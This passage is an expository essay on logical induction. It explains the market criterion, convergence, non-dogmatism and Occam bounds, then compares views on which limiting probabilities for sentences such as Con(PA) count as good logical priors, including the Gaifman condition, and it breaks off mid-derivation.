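# Logical induction and the missing account of good logical priors

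## Logical induction and the question its limit leaves open

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and revising those probabilities as proofs are found. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced it. Earlier computable methods also ended up with probabilities that obey the laws of probability theory, but the appeal of this one is that its probabilities become sensible early, often long before the relevant proofs are found. Some sentences are never proved or disproved, however, and for those the method gives surprisingly little guidance on where the probabilities should end up.

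Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, illustrates logical uncertainty by asking for the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one tenth, even though the definition of π fixes the digit. Someone who knows the definition has all the evidence they need and lacks only the computing time to work out the digit.

Standard probability theory rules out this state of mind. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is provable, and a provable sentence follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. So anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must already be certain of the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this complaint back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

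The usual defence of the probability laws has the same fault. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose probabilities break the laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker needs to know only one theorem that the bettor does not to make a Dutch book, so full protection would require knowing every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this standard so that a reasoner may lose some bets to better-informed opponents, but no opponent with limited computing power can win without limit while risking only a fixed sum.

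### The market and its criterion

The set-up begins with a base theory Γ, a set of axioms that a computer program can list. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and the principle of mathematical induction. A deductive process then lists the theorems of Γ day by day. For example, by day n it might have listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

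Meanwhile, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day, and must both buy and sell at that price. A share in a sentence φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise, so the price Pₙ(φ) on day n works as the reasoner's probability for φ that day. The reasoner's opponents, called traders, are programs that take the day number n and produce, in time polynomial in n, a rule for turning the price history into orders to buy and sell.

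These rules must be continuous, so a small change in price may cause only a small change in the order. Otherwise, the market could fail to settle on a price for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below one half". That sentence is true and worth buying at any price below one half, but false and worth selling at one half or above. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at one half, the market could not settle at any price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

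It remains to say what counts as winning, given that most sentences have no verdict on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes true everything the deductive process has listed so far. They call each such assignment a world. A trader's holdings have a definite value in each one. Collect these values over all days:

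{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W a world compatible with the theorems listed by day n }

Here Tᵢ is the trader's transaction on day i, including the cash spent or received, and W(…) is the total's value in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is a logical inductor over the base theory, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) equivalently requires that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

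A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever is not a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day t, the trader has spent about t/2 by then, and its losses can never exceed that amount. From day t on, every share is worth 1 in all remaining worlds, so the trader gains 0.50 a day without end.

For every deductive process, an algorithm can compute the prices of a market that satisfies the criterion. It sets each day's prices against a weighted mixture of all the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, by constructing traders, that every market that satisfies the criterion has two further properties.

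First, the price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ fell below p − ε and rose above p + ε infinitely often, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 2ε each time. The trader could bound its risk by never holding more than one share, and its profits would still grow without bound. So the limit P∞(φ) must exist.

Second, the limits are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1. Suppose Γ proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, but the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is less than the sum of the limiting prices of φ and ψ. A trader can then buy the disjunction and sell φ and ψ separately. Once the deductive process has ruled out φ and ψ both being true, the shares cancel in every remaining world, so the trader keeps the price difference as profit and can repeat the trade indefinitely. The argument applies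 even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

### What the limit is a distribution over

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent theory of this kind contains enough arithmetic, there are sentences it neither proves nor refutes, called its independent sentences. The best-known example for PA is Con(PA), the sentence of arithmetic that expresses PA's consistency. It states that no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction from the axioms. PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), assuming, as nearly all mathematicians do, that the axioms are true of the whole numbers.

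A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that contains PA and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation, so it contains either Con(PA) or its negation, and likewise for every other independent sentence. PA has infinitely many completions. The limit P∞ is a probability measure over them, and P∞(Con(PA)) is the total probability of those that contain Con(PA).

A model of PA is any structure in which the axioms hold. The standard model is the ordinary sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nonstandard models begin with the same sequence but also contain extra elements that are greater than every ordinary number and have no numeral. The sentences true in any one model form a completion, and every completion arises from some model in this way. Yuan therefore describes a coherent reasoner's remaining uncertainty as uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers.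 Someone who accepts Con(PA) as a new axiom discards the models in which it fails.

Con(PA) can fail in a model of PA even if PA is consistent. A model where it fails contains an element that satisfies the arithmetical condition for coding a proof of a contradiction. That element cannot be 0, 1, or any other ordinary number, because PA proves for each of those that it codes no such proof. It must be one of the extra elements, and no actual finite proof corresponds to it.

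How much we can learn about a sentence from a finite calculation depends on the sentence's form. Logicians sort arithmetical sentences into classes by their quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "for some", and three of these classes matter most here.

A Σ1 sentence is a claim that some number n passes a mechanical check, for example that a certain program halts after n steps. If the sentence is true in the standard model, PA can prove it by exhibiting such a number. A Σ1 sentence that is independent of PA is therefore false in the standard model.

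A Π1 sentence says that every n passes such a check. Con(PA) has this form, and so does the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a Π1 sentence is false, it has a counterexample, and PA can use that counterexample to refute it. A Π1 sentence that is independent of PA must therefore be true in the standard model. PA cannot use this argument to prove Con(PA), because it would first have to prove that Con(PA) is independent. That would require proving PA consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

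A Π2 sentence states that for every m there is an n such that the pair passes a check. For example, "There are infinitely many twin primes" means that for every m there is a pair of primes greater than m that differ by two. A single number may not settle such a sentence, because a search that has found no suitable n for some m may have stopped too soon, and finding one for some m does not prove that one exists for the next. Unlike with the simpler forms, independence from PA does not reveal whether a Π2 sentence is true.

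### Two kinds of limit

In every logical inductor over a base theory, the price of a decidable sentence, one that the theory either proves or refutes, goes to 1 if the sentence is a theorem and to 0 if its negation is. This settles the question of the right limit for such sentences, though convergence may take a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function can bound the time by which the price of every theorem has come within a chosen distance of 1, because such a bound would yield a program for deciding what is provable.

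The paper's non-dogmatism theorem implies that the limit for an independent sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the criterion does not otherwise determine its value. Suppose a market prices Con(PA) at 0.30 forever and a trader buys one share every day. After n days the trader is ahead by 0.70n in worlds where Con(PA) is true and behind by 0.30n in worlds where it is false. The deductive process never eliminates either kind of world, so the trader's possible losses grow without bound. The trader therefore does not exploit the market, even if the person running it is sure that PA is consistent. The same is true of a trader who sells a share every day. Capping the number of shares would bound a trader's losses but also its gains, so it still would not exploit the market.

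The same calculations work at 0.05 or 0.95. One can even build a logical inductor over PA whose price for Con(PA) settles at a chosen value, by adding to the algorithm's mixture a trader with an unlimited budget that buys below that value and sells above it.

The criterion constrains the sums and ordering of independent sentences' limiting probabilities but leaves the individual values largely free. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two independent sentences φ and ψ whose disjunction is provable. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, these shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining world, though neither sentence ever pays out individually. The same kind of trade forces the limits of Con(PA) and its negation to add up to 1. And since PA proves that if PA + Con(PA) is consistent then PA is, the consistency of the stronger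 theory cannot have a higher limiting probability than the consistency of the weaker one.

A comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out that there are only countably many logical inductors, because each is a computable sequence, and therefore only countably many limits. There are uncountably many coherent distributions, so most are not the limit of any logical inductor, though infinitely many are. *Universal Inductors*, a post on a variant of the method, raises the question of whether any two limits over the same theory must stay within a constant factor of each other. Even if they must, the constraint would be loose, since one limit could give Con(PA) a probability of 0.01 and another 0.99, which differ by a factor of about a hundred.

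The criterion allows this freedom even though every logical inductor learns a lot about the same subject. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, however fast-growing, the day-n price of the claim "PA yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. The price of the general claim Con(PA) does not tend to 1 because, as they explain, the deductive process never supplies evidence against nonstandard numbers. A logical inductor could therefore end up 99 per cent confident that PA is inconsistent while confidently expecting, at every stage, that no contradiction will appear within any length it can compute. The criterion permits this, although it would look like a bad set of beliefs to most mathematicians.

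### Why calibration does not settle the matter

An obvious reply is that good probabilities should match frequencies. There are theorems showing that logical inductors' probabilities do this, and they are among the method's main attractions, but they all concern decidable sentences.

The recurring calibration theorem concerns the price, on day n, of the nth sentence in a list of decidable sentences that a program can write down quickly. Roughly, if that price is near 0.80 infinitely often, then about 80 per cent of the sentences priced near 0.80 are true, provided that this frequency converges. Two theorems on unbiasedness strengthen this result by ruling out, under certain conditions, any systematic error that an efficient method could detect. Two more cover sequences that look random to such methods. Their main example is a list of digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function,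 which grows too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. If no efficient method can predict these digits, the price on day n of "the nth digit in this list is a 7" approaches 0.10.

That price of 0.10 is temporary, because each digit claim is decidable and its price eventually moves to 0 or 1. But a price of 0.30 for Con(PA) can be permanent, and no later verdict will show whether it was too low.

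The theorems are restricted to decidable sentences because they measure truth by provability, scoring a sentence 1 if the base theory proves it and 0 otherwise. An independent sentence and its negation would both score 0, so prices calibrated to that score would have to approach 0 for both, but coherence requires the two prices to add up to 1. Extending the theorems to independent sentences would therefore require a different standard of truth, such as truth in the standard model, which the deductive process gives no access to.

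Garrabrant and colleagues extend the results from single sentences to weighted bundles of sentences, but the bundle must have the same value in every world consistent with the base theory. One share of Con(PA) plus one share of its negation qualifies, since the pair is always worth exactly 1. The theorems apply to the pair but don't determine how to divide that value between the two sentences.

Two results show why the limit matters even though no reasoner ever reaches it. By the paper's theorem on persistence of knowledge, if the limits for an easily written list of sentences approach an easily computed pattern, then the prices come close to that pattern by day n for the nth sentence, and stay close from then on. So the limiting values shape the prices along the way, including those of independent sentences. The second result concerns new axioms. Conditioning a logical inductor over Γ on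 a sentence ψ consistent with Γ gives a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added. What a reasoner believes after accepting a new axiom therefore depends on the weights it had already given to the completions of Γ. In this role the limit is a logical prior, a starting view of everything the base theory leaves unsettled.

### What would make one limit better than another?

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, proves convergence and coherence, then asks, "What else is there to say about the limiting beliefs". It answers first with non-dogmatism. The literature contains four main responses to the larger question of what a good limit would be.

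One answer is that a limit only needs to be coherent and to give every independent sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Another view, which goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman, is that a reasoner who believes every instance of a universal claim should also believe the claim. PA proves every instance of Con(PA), so on this view the probability of Con(PA) should be 1, but no logical inductor over PA reaches that value.

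Another approach is to construct the prior from stated principles instead of taking whatever the market produces. The Demski prior, for instance, builds a theory by drawing sentences at random. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version, which draws programs that print lists of sentences.

A more sceptical view is that the traders amount to an arbitrary prior. The algorithm has to list its traders in some order and give each a weight, and those choices help determine the probabilities that independent sentences receive in the limit. A good limit would require a reason for choosing one order and set of weights over another.

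Each answer faces two more basic difficulties. A computable reasoner may be unable to approach the limit that the answer recommends. It is also disputed whether a sentence that the axioms leave open is true or false at all, and so whether a prior could be wrong about it.

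## The view that a coherent and undogmatic limit is enough

The least demanding of the four views is that a limit only needs to be coherent and undogmatic. Coherence alone is a poor standard. It is coherent to give probability 1 to every sentence in some completion of PA and 0 to every other sentence, but a reasoner with these probabilities could never learn anything. Conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 changes nothing, and conditioning on one with probability 0 means dividing by zero. The case for the view therefore depends on what logical inductors guarantee beyond coherence.

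This view starts from Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule is to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or true, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence can move a probability that starts at 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the rule to mathematics, where a reasoner should hold no extreme belief without a proof, and they trace that demand to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. They prove several theorems about how far the limit of a logical inductor meets it.

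### Why the limit never reaches 0 or 1

By the basic theorem, non-dogmatism, P∞(φ) > 0 if the base theory Γ does not refute φ, and P∞(φ) < 1 if Γ does not prove φ.

To prove the first half, suppose that Γ does not refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0 anyway. Count prices in dollars, and consider a trader who starts with one dollar. It waits until the price drops below 1/2 and buys one share, which costs at most 50 cents. When the price drops below 1/4 it buys a second share for at most 25 cents, and below 1/8 a third for at most 12.5 cents. The kth share costs at most 2⁻ᵏ dollars, so the trader's total spending never exceeds

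1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

Because the price tends to 0, it eventually passes every one of these thresholds, and the number of shares grows without limit.

In worlds where φ is false, the shares are worthless and the trader has lost at most a dollar. But Γ does not refute φ, so every day the deductive process leaves at least one world in which φ is true. If the trader holds m shares that day, its net worth in that world is at least m − 1 dollars. With bounded losses and unbounded possible gains, the trader exploits the market. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price cannot tend to 0. The second half of the theorem follows in the same way, using a trader that sells as the price approaches 1.

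In the full proof, the trader is continuous. It starts buying its kth share as the price falls below 2⁻ᵏ and completes the purchase only if the price falls far enough or stays low. A program can write out the trader's instructions for the first n days in roughly n³ log n steps, which is within the polynomial limit.

If the price of Con(PA) stays at 0.30 forever, this trader buys one share and stops, because the price never drops below 1/4. It can gain at most 70 cents. If the price settles at one in a billion, the trader stops after 29 shares, with a possible profit of just under 29 dollars. The trader can make unbounded gains from a bounded stake only if the price keeps falling towards 0, so the argument rules out a limit of 0 and no other value.

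### Giving whole theories a chance

A reasoner can be open-minded about every sentence and still be dogmatic about a theory, because a theory may have infinitely many axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose the base theory is pure logic, in a language that includes the symbol "∈" but with no axioms about it, and the limit gives each axiom of ZFC a probability of one half, independently of the others. The first ten axioms would then all hold with probability 1/1,024, and the first hundred with probability about 10⁻³⁰. The whole infinite list would have probability 0, so the reasoner would be certain that "∈" does not satisfy all the axioms, despite being undecided about each one.

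The uniform non-dogmatism theorem rules this out. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be any list of sentences that a program can produce and that are jointly consistent with Γ. Then there is some ε > 0 such that P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n. To apply the theorem to ZFC, let φₙ be the conjunction of the first n axioms. The probability of these conjunctions can only fall as n grows, but it never falls below ε, so the completions that contain all of ZFC have a total probability of at least ε. (This assumes that ZFC is consistent.)

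The proof uses a series of traders. Trader k buys sentences from the list only when they cost less than 1/(k + 1) dollars, and it stops once it has k + 1 shares, so it never spends more than a dollar. For example, if each axiom independently had even odds, the conjunction of the first ten would cost about a tenth of a cent. Trader 500 could buy its full 501 shares for about 49 cents, and since the axioms are jointly consistent, there would always be a world in which those shares paid 501 dollars. If the theorem failed, every trader in the series would eventually fill its quota, and trader k could gain at least k dollars.

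None of these traders exploits the market alone, because each one's gains are bounded. But a single trader can combine scaled-down copies of many of them. For each j, it copies trader number j·2ʲ and divides that trader's purchases by 2ʲ. The stakes add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, while the jth copy alone can gain j dollars. The combined trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor.

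The universal inductor, a variant that prices infinite strings of bits instead of sentences, shows how much the limit depends on the traders. *What are Universal Inductors again*, a post that fills in its construction, gives even odds each day to every bit beyond the most distant one that any trader has considered so far, independently of the rest. If the bits stand for sentences, then an infinite list of axioms has probability 0 on every day, as in the ZFC example. Yet in the limit every consistent theory that a program can list has a positive probability, because the traders eventually reach each axiom and correct its default even odds.

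The restriction to lists that a program can produce matters. The sentences true in the standard model also form a consistent theory, but no program can list them, and every logical inductor over PA gives that theory a limiting probability of 0. If the probability were positive, the theory would account for more than half of the limiting probability of some sentence A. One could then tell whether any sentence B is true by checking whether A and B together have more than half of A's probability. This test would give a formula of arithmetic that defines arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

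Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, use Tarski's theorem to compare two standards for a prior. No formula of arithmetic can define a prior that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. They find that priors whose laws refer to provability instead can have fairly simple definitions, though not computable ones. A defender of the modest view can take some encouragement from this, because coherence as defined here requires certainty only about theorems.

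### How much simplicity counts for

Neither theorem so far puts a number on the distance from 0 and 1. The Occam bounds do, using the prefix complexity κ(φ) of a sentence. This is the length in bits of the shortest string that makes a fixed universal computer print φ without reading any further input. A short or highly regular sentence has a low prefix complexity, while a long one with no pattern has a high one. By the theorem, every logical inductor has a constant C > 0 such that

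P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ does not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ does not prove φ.

An independent sentence with a prefix complexity of 10 bits has a probability of at least C/1,024. At 100 bits the bound is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ times C, and at 300 bits it is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ times C. The upper bound is correspondingly close to 1, so for a 300-bit sentence the theorem excludes only probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1.

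The constant is also unspecified, because the proof shows only by contradiction that one exists. It uses a series of traders, in which trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of each sentence φ, but only at prices below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1). Trader k therefore spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ and, because κ is prefix complexity, at most a dollar over all sentences. (No program can compute κ exactly, so the traders use estimates of 2^(−κ(φ)) that approach it from below.) If no constant worked, each trader k would buy its full k + 1 shares of some sentence, and a combined trader like the earlier one would exploit the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited, so some constant must work.

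No single constant C works for all logical inductors either. The limiting probability of Con(PA) can be set almost at will, so one inductor might assign it 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the limit. If Con(PA) had a prefix complexity of 300 bits, that inductor's C could be no greater than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Smaller limits for Con(PA) would force C arbitrarily close to 0.

The Occam bounds give simpler sentences only a higher minimum probability, so a complicated sentence may still end up far more probable than a simple one. The bounds are also nearly the same for a sentence and its negation, since a program that prints one needs only a few more instructions to print the other. Simplicity as measured here therefore gives almost no reason to favour either Con(PA) or its negation.

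### Learning from data

The next result is probably the best argument for the view. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting a sequence of bits, now known as the universal semimeasure. It is a mixture of all computable ways of generating such sequences, with more weight on the simple ones. It is called a semimeasure because some programs stop producing bits, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. No program can compute it, but it predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a fixed amount of error.

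To compare a logical inductor with this ideal, Garrabrant and colleagues add new symbols b₁, b₂, … to the language, none of which appears in the base theory. Each can be true or false, like an unseen bit of data. Write P∞(σ) for the limiting probability that these symbols begin with the bit string σ, and M(σ) for the weight that the universal semimeasure gives to σ. The domination theorem provides a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string σ,

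P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ).

If a forecaster loses −log₂ p points whenever it gave probability p to the bit that then appeared, its total loss for a string is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole string. If C were 2⁻²⁰, the limit of the logical inductor would lose at most 20 points more than Solomonoff's mixture over the entire sequence, even if the sequence ran to billions of bits. So a limit that leaves Con(PA) uncertain still makes excellent predictions about data.

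The reverse inequality fails. For any constant, there is a string to which P∞ gives more than that constant times M's weight. The proof uses two groups of computer programs: those that halt on input 0 and output 0, and those that halt on input 0 and output 1. A program can list the members of either group. But no program can sort all programs, including those that never halt, into two classes so that the first group falls entirely in one class and the second entirely in the other.

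Let bit n record the side on which program n goes. The condition that the bits keep the two groups apart is a consistent list of sentences that a program can produce, so by uniform non-dogmatism P∞ gives it a positive probability. The universal semimeasure gives it 0. If it instead gave the separating sequences a total weight of r > 0, there would be a length at which the opening strings of these sequences have a combined weight of at most 1.2r. One could then sort program n by computing better and better lower estimates of the semimeasure until they account for at least 0.8r of this weight, and following the majority on bit n. If the majority were wrong, at least 0.4r would be on sequences that fail to separate the groups, which would leave at most 0.8r for the ones that do, although their weight is r. So the method would never make a mistake, which contradicts the fact that no program can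 do the sorting.

A logical inductor over pure logic also gives positive probability to the set of completions of PA, and the universal semimeasure doesn't. One therefore can't get a good logical prior simply by conditioning Solomonoff's mixture on the axioms of PA one after another, because the joint probability of the axioms shrinks towards 0 and the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved. P∞ avoids this because its approximations can fall as well as rise, whereas a semimeasure's can only rise.

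### Any one day can go wrong

All these guarantees concern the limit. On any particular day, a logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule arbitrarily badly. By the theorem on closure under finite perturbations, changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23, which leaves the market a logical inductor.

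The proof turns any trader that exploits one of the markets into a trader that exploits the other. If the two markets agree from day N onwards, the new trader runs the old one's strategy but feeds it the old market's prices for the days before N, which it can store as a fixed table. From day N onwards, the two traders make identical trades at identical prices. The value of their holdings can therefore differ by at most a fixed amount from the early days, so if the old trader's gains are unbounded, the new trader's are too.

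This is a serious limitation for anyone who has to stop on a particular day and use that day's prices, because the criterion alone does not restrict them. More reassuringly, a logical inductor can recover from misplaced certainty, whereas an ordinary Bayesian who gives a hypothesis probability 0 can never recover by conditioning. For example, a logical inductor that is certain on day 23 that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four will correct the error, because the traders can keep betting against it on later days.

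### A comparison with subjective Bayesianism

The modest view closely resembles subjective Bayesianism about ordinary probability. Subjective Bayesians require a person's probabilities to be coherent, and many add that the person should not assign probability 0 or 1 to anything that could turn out either way. Beyond that, they leave the prior to the individual, so two people with the same evidence may disagree without either being irrational.

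Logical induction improves on the usual argument for this position. The classical Dutch book argument does not support open-mindedness, because someone who sells a bet on a contingent claim for nothing can lose money but is not certain to. With logical inductors, open-mindedness follows from the same ban on exploitation that gives coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that writers have wanted from a good reasoner, not all of which are compatible. They designed their criterion to secure only two, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and ten more followed. They regard this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, much as the many consequences of the no-Dutch-book condition support Bayesian probability. The four open problems they list at the end do not include how to choose among limits.

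An obvious objection to stopping here is that lower and upper bounds exclude extreme probabilities but give no reason to prefer any particular value among the rest. An inductor can satisfy every theorem in this section and still have a limiting probability of 0.01 or 0.99 for Con(PA).

Defenders can reply that a reasoner needs only a positive probability in order to learn. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* makes the similar point that a reasoner with undogmatic beliefs can condition on a sentence that nobody has yet proved or refuted and still have coherent beliefs afterwards. In *What Logics of Induction are There?*, Norton describes a limit theorem that holds even when the prior is small. If a hypothesis H has a positive prior probability and entails a series of observations E₁, E₂, and so on, then the probability of the next observation, given all the earlier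 ones, approaches 1.

The reason is that the first n observations together can never be less probable than H. If H has a prior of 2⁻³⁰⁰, the reasoner can give the next observation a probability of one half or less at most 300 times, since each time at least halves the joint probability. After the last of these, the reasoner will always expect the next observation to occur. The tiny number in the Occam bound therefore seems much less of a weakness, at least for predicting data.

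This reply doesn't carry over to Con(PA). PA already proves every instance of Con(PA), so the observations Con(PA) entails all have probability 1 in the limit, and conditioning on them doesn't change its probability. Norton's theorem is in any case about confidence in what a hypothesis entails, not confidence in the hypothesis itself.

A defender might instead point out that the limit's probability for Con(PA) stops mattering once the reasoner adopts Con(PA) as an axiom. Conditioning on it raises its probability to 1, whether it began at 0.01 or 0.99. That is true, but the earlier probability was supposed to help the reasoner decide whether to adopt the axiom. The new beliefs also depend on the weights the old limit gave to the completions that contain Con(PA), and the theorems constrain those weights almost as little as they constrain the original probability.

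The dispute has a parallel in the debate over objective Bayesianism, the view that at least some probabilities are fixed by logic. Franklin's *Resurrecting Logical Probability* defends that view against the charge that there is no consistent way to choose priors. Franklin replies that disagreement over priors does not matter within limits, because priors are imprecise or carry little weight, and that real disagreements usually come from differences in background information. A defender of the modest view could not easily use either reply. Two logical inductors over PA eventually receive the same theorems, so different information cannot explain why one ends at 0.01 and the other at 0.99. The prior also carries more than a little weight when no further evidence will ever arrive to outweigh it.

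Franklin also argues that logical grounds can separate reasonable priors from unreasonable ones. If he is right, the modest view is incomplete, because there would be reasons to prefer some coherent and undogmatic limits to others. To resist this, its defenders would have to maintain that nothing makes 0.99 a better probability for Con(PA) than 0.01. That is an uncomfortable position for anyone who believes the axioms of PA, because they already have a reason to think PA is consistent.

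## The view that a universal claim should be believed when all its instances are

For each number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction. On this view, a reasoner who is certain of every one of these instances should also be certain of the general claim, Con(PA). Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, introduced the condition behind the view, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it the Gaifman condition two years later. For a prior P and a property φ of numbers, it requires that

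P(for some x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) or φ(1) or … or φ(n)),

P(for every x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)),

with both limits taken as n grows. The two formulas are equivalent, because "every x has φ" is the negation of "some x lacks φ".

Coherence already implies half of the second formula. The universal claim implies each finite conjunction of its instances, so it can't be more probable than any of them. The probabilities of the conjunctions can't rise as n grows, so they approach a limit, and the probability of the universal claim is at most that limit. Gaifman's condition adds that the two must be equal.

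The condition does not make universal claims probable in general. If a reasoner treats φ(0), φ(1) and so on like tosses of a fair coin, the probabilities of their conjunctions shrink to 0, so the universal claim must have probability 0. But every finite conjunction of the instances of Con(PA) is a theorem and therefore has probability 1, so the condition requires P(Con(PA)) = 1.

### When the instances exhaust the claim

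The condition is motivated by the fact that if the numerals name everything there is, a false universal claim must have a false instance at some numeral. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) builds this assumption into its framework. It adds symbols for empirical matters to the language of arithmetic and lets their meaning vary from model to model, but every model contains the standard numbers and nothing else. Arithmetical truths therefore have probability 1 from the start, and only statements that use the empirical symbols can be uncertain.

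Mercier and colleagues prove that fixing the domain in this way implies Gaifman's condition. If every element has a numeral, the models in which "some x has φ" is true are exactly those in which φ(0) is true, or φ(1), or φ(2), and so on. Probability measures are countably additive, so the probability of this infinite union is the limit of the probabilities of the finite unions, as in the first formula.

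They find the assumption natural when the individuals form a sequence of observations. The claim that all swans are white then amounts to a list of claims, one about each swan in the sequence. The assumption is less natural if the sequence might leave some swans out.

A prior can violate the condition and still be countably additive. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) show in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that every coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences is countably additive over models. They use the compactness theorem of logic, by which a set of sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets has one.

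By countable additivity, the probabilities of the finite conjunctions of instances converge to the total probability of the completions that contain every instance. Some of these completions may also contain the negation of the universal claim. The total probability of those that do is the difference between the limit and the probability of the universal claim, and Gaifman's condition requires this difference to be zero.

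### Every logical inductor over PA violates the condition

Let φ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction from PA". PA proves φ(n) for each n by a finite calculation, so P∞(φ(n)) = 1, and the same holds for every finite conjunction of these sentences. Gaifman's condition would therefore require P∞(Con(PA)) = 1. But PA does not prove Con(PA), so by non-dogmatism P∞(Con(PA)) < 1.

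If P∞(Con(PA)) is 0.30, the gap of 0.70 is the probability assigned to completions that contain every instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … and also the sentence "some x codes a proof of a contradiction". These completions are true only in nonstandard models.

Garrabrant and colleagues include a version of Gaifman's demand, under the name Gaifman inductivity, in their list of desirable properties, but they acknowledge that logical inductors do not have it.

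The condition requires far more than certainty about Con(PA). Mercier and colleagues prove that any coherent prior over PA that satisfies it must give probability 1 to every sentence of arithmetic true in the standard model and 0 to every sentence false in it. The proof is by induction on quantifier complexity.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so each has probability 1. If a Σ1 sentence is false, PA refutes each of its instances, so every finite disjunction of them has probability 0, and by Gaifman's condition the sentence does too. Π1 sentences are negations of Σ1 sentences, so they also have probability 1 if true and 0 if false.

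For each m, the Π2 sentence "there are infinitely many twin primes" has the Σ1 instance "there is a pair of twin primes above m". If all these instances are true, they all have probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the whole sentence. If one of them is false, that instance has probability 0, and so does the whole sentence. The same step works for sentences with any number of quantifiers.

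Over PA, exactly one coherent prior satisfies the Gaifman condition. It puts all its probability on the completion consisting of the sentences true in the standard model, whereas every logical inductor over PA gives that completion a limiting probability of 0. The Gaifman view has the advantage of fully specifying what the limit should be for arithmetic, but no computable process can converge to that limit.

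### A law about a new predicate

A logical inductor can fail to become certain of a law after seeing every instance of it, even in a case that looks more like ordinary science. Suppose we add to the language of PA a predicate B that none of the axioms mentions. B(n) might record that the nth raven observed is black. The law "B holds of every x" is consistent with PA, so its limiting probability is positive.

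The law has a rival, which consists of the following infinite list of sentences:

B(0), B(1), B(2), …, and "there is an x for which B fails".

The list is consistent with PA, although it looks contradictory. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, so it would include B(n) only for n up to some N. Those sentences are all true of the ordinary numbers if B holds up to N and fails at N + 1, so no contradiction can follow from them.

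Hutter and colleagues give a simple model of this kind for a weaker theory, which has a successor function but no addition or multiplication. After the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., the model has a second row of elements that is endless in both directions. B holds everywhere except at one element c in the second row. Every term in the language names an ordinary number, so every instance of the law is true even though the law is false. A prior concentrated on this model would give each instance probability 1 and the law probability 0.

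Mathematical induction doesn't rule out the rival. Deriving the law by induction requires B(0) and the premise that whenever B holds of x, it holds of x + 1. The instances don't imply the second premise, which is itself a universal claim and fails in this model at the element just before c.

Since a program can list the rival's sentences, uniform non-dogmatism gives the rival a positive limiting probability. Suppose that the law has probability 0.20 and the rival 0.05. The other 0.75 then lies on completions in which B fails at some numeral. After the reasoner has conditioned on B(0), …, B(n), the probability of the law is

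P∞(law | B(0), …, B(n)) = 0.20 / P∞(B(0) and … and B(n)).

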